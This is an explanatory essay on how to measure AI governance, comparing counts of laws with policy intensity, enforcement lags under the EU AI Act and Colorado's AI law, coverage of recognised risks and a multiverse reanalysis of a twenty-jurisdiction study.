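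The same chapter warns that countries without a national AI strategy, particularly in Africa, "risk falling behind in AI governance and readiness". The warning is based on the consultancy Oxford Insights' list of published strategies. By that measure, Kenya has caught up, although it has no binding rules on general-purpose AI, and a country that regulated AI without publishing a strategy would appear to lag.

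*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* calls legislative activity on AI "real and accelerating" and points to the AI Index's G20 count, so the same objection applies. It also notes that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and harms, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. Incident counts are closer than law counts to what people worry about, but they also depend on how many people use AI and how hard others look for failures.

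A Chilean expert whom the researchers interviewed argued that regulators who know their own sector can keep pace with AI better than a legislature can. The evidence was a single case, in which chatbots on Chilean shopping sites began to identify themselves as AI after the national consumer agency recommended transparency about AI. The counts above do not measure this kind of effect on behaviour.

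### Two rising lines without a shared unit

Charts that plot the number of laws and AI capability together can't show which is rising faster, because the two lines have different units.

Suppose a capability index rises from 100 to 150 while the number of AI laws rises from 10 to 20. Laws have grown by 100% and capability by 50%, so governance seems to be growing faster than AI capability. But the starting value of such an index is often arbitrary. If the index had started at 20, the same progress would have taken it to 70, a rise of 250%, and governance would seem to be falling behind. The designer of a chart with two vertical axes can likewise create either impression by stretching one axis.

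Changes in method introduce errors into growth rates, but even perfect counts of laws would not show whether governance is keeping pace with AI, because nobody knows how many laws a doubling of capability requires. It may require none if existing law already covers the new uses.

### Policy density and policy intensity

Political scientists distinguish policy density from policy intensity. Density is the number of policies or instruments in force in a field. Intensity covers how much those policies demand, from whom, and how they are enforced.

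The data on general-purpose AI in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* show how far the two can diverge.

| Jurisdiction | Instruments | Provisions | Provisions in binding law |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 16 | 44 | 12 |
| India | 9 | 20 | 1 |
| South Korea | 5 | 16 | 8 |
| Japan | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| Israel | 3 | 8 | 0 |

Britain has three times as many instruments as South Korea. But its 12 binding provisions are all in two laws, on online safety and on crime and policing, and none puts a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model. South Korea's framework act and the decree under it do put duties on developers. Britain therefore ranks higher than South Korea on density but lower on the part of intensity that concerns developers.

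A new law can lower intensity. In July 2026 the EU amended its AI Act with a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the duties for high-risk systems and weakened a duty on staff training. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI, and now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. The regulation also added a ban, which raised intensity.

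### How other fields measure intensity

Climate researchers faced this problem earlier. Schaffrin, Sewerin and Seubert (2015), in *Toward a Comparative Measure of Climate Policy Output*, score each policy instrument on six features:

- its objectives, or how ambitious its target is
- its scope, or how much of the sector it covers
- its integration with other policies
- its budget
- its implementation, including who carries it out and what sanctions they have
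- its monitoring

The six scores give the instrument's intensity, and the sum of these intensities across all instruments gives a country's Index of Climate Policy Activity. The researchers tried it on energy production in Austria, Germany and the United Kingdom from 1998 to 2010. Because the index is a sum, it still mixes density with intensity. Ten instruments that each score 0.1 add as much as one that scores 1, so the average score is also needed to judge how demanding the policies are.

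The OECD's climate framework scores each policy from 0 to 10 for stringency. A country scores 0 for a policy it lacks, and its other policies are ranked against the values for other countries and years in the data. This works fairly well for a carbon tax, because a tax of 100 euros per tonne is clearly stricter than one of 20.

AI laws contain few quantities that can be compared directly across jurisdictions. The closest is the amount of computing power used in training, which the EU and South Korea both use to identify the most capable models. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations and South Korea's is 10^26, but that doesn't necessarily make the EU's ten times stricter, and a single stringency score would hide how the two differ. A developer whose model exceeds the EU's threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, while South Korea's threshold is one of three conditions, all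 of which a model must meet.

RegData, from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, uses software instead of human judgement. The software searches US federal regulations for words and phrases that usually signal a restriction, such as "shall", "must", "may not" and "prohibited", counts them, and estimates which industries each passage affects. The method is cheap, anyone can repeat it, and it detects when a regulation grows from ten pages to a thousand.

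The same method could give misleading results for AI law. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) provides that the high-risk rules "shall apply" from later dates, and a word count would record this postponement as a restriction. It would also count the clause that nothing "shall prevent" the EU's AI Office from using certain information, even though that clause gives the regulator more freedom. And it would give the same weight to a "must" that requires one notice and a "must" that introduces a list of twenty safety tests.

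### Objections to weighting

Someone has to choose the weights for any intensity score. Two sets of rules on automated decisions, both due to start on 1 January 2027, show why this is difficult. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them.

Colorado's law has the wider scope. It applies to organisations of any size, including non-profits, and to software that guides or assists a decision, if its output has more than a trivial effect. California's rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, and only if the software makes a significant decision without real human involvement. But California requires a more detailed advance notice, and businesses must generally offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

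Suppose a coder gives Colorado 0.9 for scope and 0.5 for demands, and California 0.4 and 0.8. With equal weights, Colorado scores 0.70 and California 0.60. If demands count double, Colorado scores 0.63 and California 0.67. Both weightings are defensible, and the ranking depends on which one the team picks.

Equal weights are also a choice, and they allow, for instance, a large budget to make up for a complete lack of monitoring. A team could multiply the scores instead of averaging them, so that a zero on enforcement makes the whole score zero. That would suit a study of what companies can be forced to do, but it would give all voluntary guidance a score of zero.

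Weighting AI rules by their legal form would understate the force of some official guidance. A Japanese expert told researchers in the twenty-jurisdiction study that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, the central bank's AI guidance is formally soft law, but a bank that ignores it risks losing its licence. Weights could instead reflect how people respond to the rules, but this would require interviews in every country, and coders would probably agree less often than they do on whether a text is a statute.

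Intensity can still be measured, but these difficulties are a reason to publish the separate scores, so that readers can apply their own weights, and to check whether a conclusion holds under several sets of weights.

### General-purpose AI rules in twenty jurisdictions

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, which the training programme Arcadia Impact published in August 2026, comes closest so far to measuring the intensity of AI law. It covers 19 countries and the EU, none of which had a frontier AI developer when the researchers chose them, so it excludes the United States and China.

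Five researchers divided the jurisdictions between them and searched official sources with the same list of terms, translated where necessary. They looked for provisions in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models or checking claims about them, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. By default, they treated each relevant section of an instrument as one record. For each record, they noted who had the duty, how firmly the text expressed it and the consequences of ignoring it.

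They also recorded a "confirmed absence" if a full search of a jurisdiction's sources found nothing in one of the four areas. If they could not complete the search, they marked the area as uncertain. Most trackers leave a blank in both cases.

The search found 382 provisions in 101 instruments. Only 85 (22%) are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for 44 of those. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation, only 6 (4%) are binding. The researchers conclude that the jurisdictions "converge on form, but diverge on force", meaning that most address the same subjects but few legally require any action on them.

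The dataset contains 205 confirmed absences, but twenty jurisdictions and four areas make only 80 combinations, so the researchers must have recorded many absences for smaller units, probably single instruments. In their summary table, which gives some regions their own rows, 25 of the 92 boxes are empty. That share is a better guide than the total to how often a place lacks rules in an area. The text and the table are also inconsistent about whether Taiwan has any evaluation provisions.

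Outside experts checked the findings for every jurisdiction, through interviews for Canada, Chile and Japan and in writing for the rest. Expert review is a good way to find missing laws, but it doesn't measure intercoder reliability, which matters here because each jurisdiction had one main researcher. If one researcher read "should" more strictly than the others, the resulting inconsistency in coding would look like a real difference between jurisdictions.

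The study's design also limits what its results show. The researchers chose the jurisdictions deliberately, so the 22% is not a global estimate. They excluded defence and national security, where many rules are secret. They based the four areas partly on the EU's AI Act, which helps explain why the EU covers them best. They coded only what the texts require, so the results don't measure compliance.

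### The lag from a recognised risk to an enforceable duty

A claim about whether governance is keeping pace with AI can be tested once both are measured in the same unit, the simplest of which is time. A researcher can pick a risk and record when a government recognised it and when someone first had an enforceable duty to deal with it.

The EU's AI Act shows how much a test of whether governance is keeping pace depends on which two dates it compares. The European Commission proposed the act in April 2021, and the final text is dated 13 June 2024. Its provisions apply in stages, and the Digital Omnibus moved some of their start dates.

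| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date now | Months from the 2021 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged | 45 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | Not in the proposal |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 79 (originally 63) |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 87 (originally 75) |
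| Ban on systems for making sexual images without consent | – | 2 December 2026 | Not in the proposal |

For hiring software, drafting and negotiation took about 38 of the 79 months. The rest is the wait between adoption and application.

The starting point is debatable. The Commission had already classed recruitment software as high-risk in a February 2020 white paper, and starting there would add 14 months to the lag. The first well-documented case of a biased hiring tool could also be the starting point. The date of a proposal is easy to verify, but using it makes slow governments look faster, because a government that ignores a risk for ten years and then acts quickly gets a short lag.

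The end point is no easier to choose, because a duty can apply before anyone can enforce it. The ban on social scoring applied from February 2025, but the act's chapter on penalties applied only from that August. Enforcement started in August 2026, according to a timeline from the European Parliament's *AI Act*, updated in October 2026. The lag for the ban is 45, 51 or 63 months, depending on which date is used as the end point.

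Existing systems can also be exempt from a duty after it takes effect. A high-risk system already on the EU market when the rules begin to apply stays exempt until its design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A coder who recorded only the December 2027 start date would overstate how many hiring tools the rules cover on that day.

Planned start dates are unreliable because legislators can postpone them shortly before they arrive. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's guide, records that the postponement of the high-risk duties took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before they were due to start. Legislators said they delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first of the standards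 came out only in October 2026. On 5 December 2026, the hiring duties had been in development for 67 months and were still a year from taking effect.

Coders should take dates from the legal text, because even official sources can get them wrong. The European Parliament's timeline lists 29 May 2026 as the date Parliament and the Council adopted the Omnibus, but the text itself dates Parliament's vote to 16 June and the Council's decision to 29 June.

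### Colorado's AI law

Colorado took about a month to pass its AI Act, from April to May 2024, while the EU took three years to pass its own. Colorado's law was meant to protect people from discrimination by algorithms in decisions such as hiring and lending. Its start date then moved twice.

| Act | Start date | Months after the governor signed the 2024 law |
|---|---|---|
| Original law, 2024 | 1 February 2026 | 20 |
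| Postponement, 2025 | 30 June 2026 | 25 |
| Replacement, 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 31 |

Colorado's 2024 AI law never applied. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reports that SB 26-189 repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026. The change was easy to miss. On 8 June, Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026) still said the country's "first real artificial-intelligence enforcement deadline" was 22 days away.

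A running total of enacted laws would include three Colorado acts on the subject in three years, but none of these duties was in force during that time.

Whether the lag ends on 1 January 2027 depends on what counts as the same duty. Under the new, narrower law, organisations must tell people when they use the software for an important decision. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation must also explain the software's role and how to correct wrong data. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents the revision as a shift of focus from the technology to its results. A coder who accepts that view would record the lag as ending in January, but one who thinks that explaining a decision is no substitute for preventing discrimination would record the original duty as still missing.

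It also depends on enforcement. 葉 (2026), in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, a news report from Taiwan, reports that Colorado's attorney general enforces the law and that individuals cannot sue under it. Until 2030, organisations have 60 days to fix a violation unless it was deliberate or repeated. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a submission from the US Chamber of Commerce, notes that the attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. The detailed rules were still in draft when the office held a hearing on them on 26 October.

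Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that enforcement is suspended after the AI company xAI challenged the 2024 law in court. There was nothing to enforce in October because the new duties had not started. If a suspension continued after 1 January, the duty would apply but could not be enforced, as was the case at first with the EU's ban on social scoring.

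### Risks that are still waiting

Two case studies can't show whether governments respond quickly in general. A larger study has to measure the lag for risks that no duty covers yet as well as those that one does, because leaving out the uncovered risks would exclude the longest waits.

Suppose a government recognised ten risks five years ago. Four now have enforceable duties, which took 2, 3, 3 and 4 years. The average of these lags is 3 years, but it leaves out the six risks that have waited 5 years without a duty. Across all ten, the median wait is more than 5 years. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, would work here too. It counts each unfinished wait as "at least 5 years" instead of dropping it.

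### The share of listed risks with binding rules

Another test uses risks as the unit:

coverage = recognised risks with a binding rule in force / all recognised risks

Coverage, the share of recognised risks that have binding rules, can fall while the number of laws rises. Suppose a government recognises 10 risks and has binding rules for 5, so coverage is 50%. If three years later it recognises 16 and has rules for 7, coverage is 44%. By this measure the government has fallen further behind, and both sides of an argument about its progress could check the result.

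The list of risks should come from someone other than the people who code the laws, because coders might leave out risks that no law addresses. The team also has to calculate the share of listed risks that have rules. The 54% figure in the twenty-jurisdiction study is instead the share of prohibitions that fall within the areas that an international expert meeting, the Athens Roundtable, judged to need firm limits. Most of those prohibitions concern manipulation, children's safety or human rights. The researchers found only one prohibition concerning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none on AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks. More such prohibitions may exist in the defence laws that the study left out.

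A single coding decision can change the result when so few rules are binding. The study's abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU puts a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but its section on evaluation lists Article 30 of South Korea's framework act as such a duty. Counting South Korea raises the number of jurisdictions with such a duty of their own from 1 to 2 of 20.

### Enforcement capacity and enforcement actions

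A binding rule has little effect if nobody can detect or punish a violation. Researchers can measure enforcement in stages: whether a regulator has legal powers, whether it has the staff and money to use them, and what enforcement action it takes.

The twenty-jurisdiction study, which covers the first stage, identified 144 bodies with a role in governing AI, of which 48% have enforcement powers. Only 4 of the 31 bodies designed specifically for AI have such powers, and one of those is a commissioner proposed in a Kenyan bill. Most of the national AI safety institutes can test models but can't act on what they find. Detection is also weak, since 56% of the 127 prohibitions mention no way of noticing a breach.

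Legal powers are a poor guide to the later stages. A regulator with full powers and three employees would look strong in this data. A tracker should also record budgets, technical staff numbers, and counts of complaints, investigations, orders and fines.

The EU will make some of this easier to count. Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office has to publish its decisions on violations by the companies it supervises, including the companies' names and any penalties. When a national authority asks it to act, it has four months to agree or explain why it won't. Researchers could check how often it meets that deadline.

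A year without fines could mean that companies obey the rules, that the regulator isn't looking, or that it prefers to settle problems informally. Random inspections would help distinguish these explanations because they give an estimate of how many companies break the rules, including those nobody has complained about.

### Rerunning a finding under different counting rules

Each of these tests requires choices about what to include, what to count as one item and how to weight each item. A team can list the reasonable options, repeat the analysis with every combination and report how often the finding holds. Statisticians call this a multiverse analysis.

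In an invented example, a state's legislators claim that AI regulation grew in 2026. The state passed these laws:

| Invented example | Laws, 2025 | Laws, 2026 | Provisions, 2025 | Provisions, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget lines and passing mentions | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Rules for the government's own use of AI | 12 | 10 | 36 | 28 |
| Duties on companies, without penalties | 6 | 2 | 12 | 6 |
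| Duties on companies, with penalties | 4 | 5 | 8 | 20 |

The test combines three inclusion rules (everything, everything except budget lines and passing mentions, or only duties on companies), two units (laws or provisions) and two weightings (all items counted equally, or items with penalties counted three times). For each of the twelve combinations, the next table shows the 2025 total followed by the 2026 total.

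| Inclusion rule | Laws, equal | Laws, penalties triple | Provisions, equal | Provisions, penalties triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 32 → 37 | 40 → 47 | 66 → 74 | 82 → 114 |
| Without budget lines and passing mentions | 22 → 17 | 30 → 27 | 56 → 54 | 72 → 94 |
| Only duties on companies | 10 → 7 | 18 → 17 | 20 → 26 | 36 → 66 |

Regulation grew in 7 of the 12 results. This does not mean the claim has a 58% probability of being true, since the results share the same data and some fit the question better than others. Growth appears in 5 of the 6 results that count provisions but only 2 of the 6 that count laws, and those two include budget lines. For readers interested in the burden on companies, only the bottom row is relevant. The result there depends on whether laws or provisions are counted, because the state passed fewer such laws, but they were longer and had more penalties.

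As with prompts and reliability statistics, the team should choose its options before seeing the results.

The main finding of the twenty-jurisdiction study holds up under a similar check. Its researchers reran their analysis without 12 instruments that qualified only because they define generative AI, or something similar, by what it produces. These instruments contained 12% of the provisions and were less often binding than the rest, so removing them would raise the binding share from 22% to 25% at most. Readers can calculate other variants from the published totals.

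| Counting rule | Binding share |
|---|---|
| All provisions | 22% (85 of 382) |
| Provisions, without the 12 instruments | 22 to 25% |
| Instruments | 20% (20 of 101) |
| Provisions, with guidance from bodies that have enforcement powers counted as binding | 37% at most (140 of 382) |
| Jurisdictions with at least one binding provision | 50 or 55% (10 or 11 of 20) |

The finding that most rules on general-purpose AI in these jurisdictions are not binding holds in the first four rows. The last row measures something different, and its number also depends on the unit chosen. The study reports ten jurisdictions with no binding provision but names only nine. The tenth is probably the United Arab Emirates, whose only binding provisions come from a financial free zone in Dubai.

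### Why more or faster law is not always better

All these tests assume that a shorter lag and wider coverage are better, which the AI Act gives reason to doubt. The 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models until Parliament and the Council added one during the negotiations. If the EU had adopted the proposal within a year, it would have scored well on lag, but the law would have had nothing specific on the models behind ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022.

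In 1980, the technology critic David Collingridge described a dilemma: a technology is easy to control early on, when nobody knows what harm it will do, but hard to change by the time the harm is clear. A short lag before regulation can therefore mean that a government acted before it understood the problem. Colorado, for example, passed its AI law in about a month and then spent two years postponing and rewriting it.

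Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act overregulates and places excessive demands on high-risk systems. On this view, the Digital Omnibus was a missed opportunity because it mostly postponed deadlines and left the demands in place. A lag measure would record the postponement as governance falling behind, while Raposo would say that the EU should have used the time to remove duties.

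Businesses also need time to comply. Crenshaw asks Colorado for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties, and complains that the state has published no estimate of compliance costs. The request is unsurprising, since the Chamber of Commerce represents the companies that would pay, but the EU's legislators gave a similar reason for their own delay, saying that starting without standards risked a significant increase in costs.

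Delay also harms people, though not the same people. A job applicant wrongly rejected by hiring software in early 2027 will not have the protection that the AI Act was originally due to provide from August 2026, whereas the same applicant in Colorado could at least ask why they were rejected.

To find out whether a law improves matters, researchers have to look at what happens to people. Colorado's law takes effect in January 2027, so they could compare how often employers correct mistaken rejections before and after that date, both in Colorado and in a neighbouring state without such a law. If corrections became more common only in Colorado, that would be evidence that the law works. Researchers would need to start collecting data now, because they could not collect the 2026 data later.
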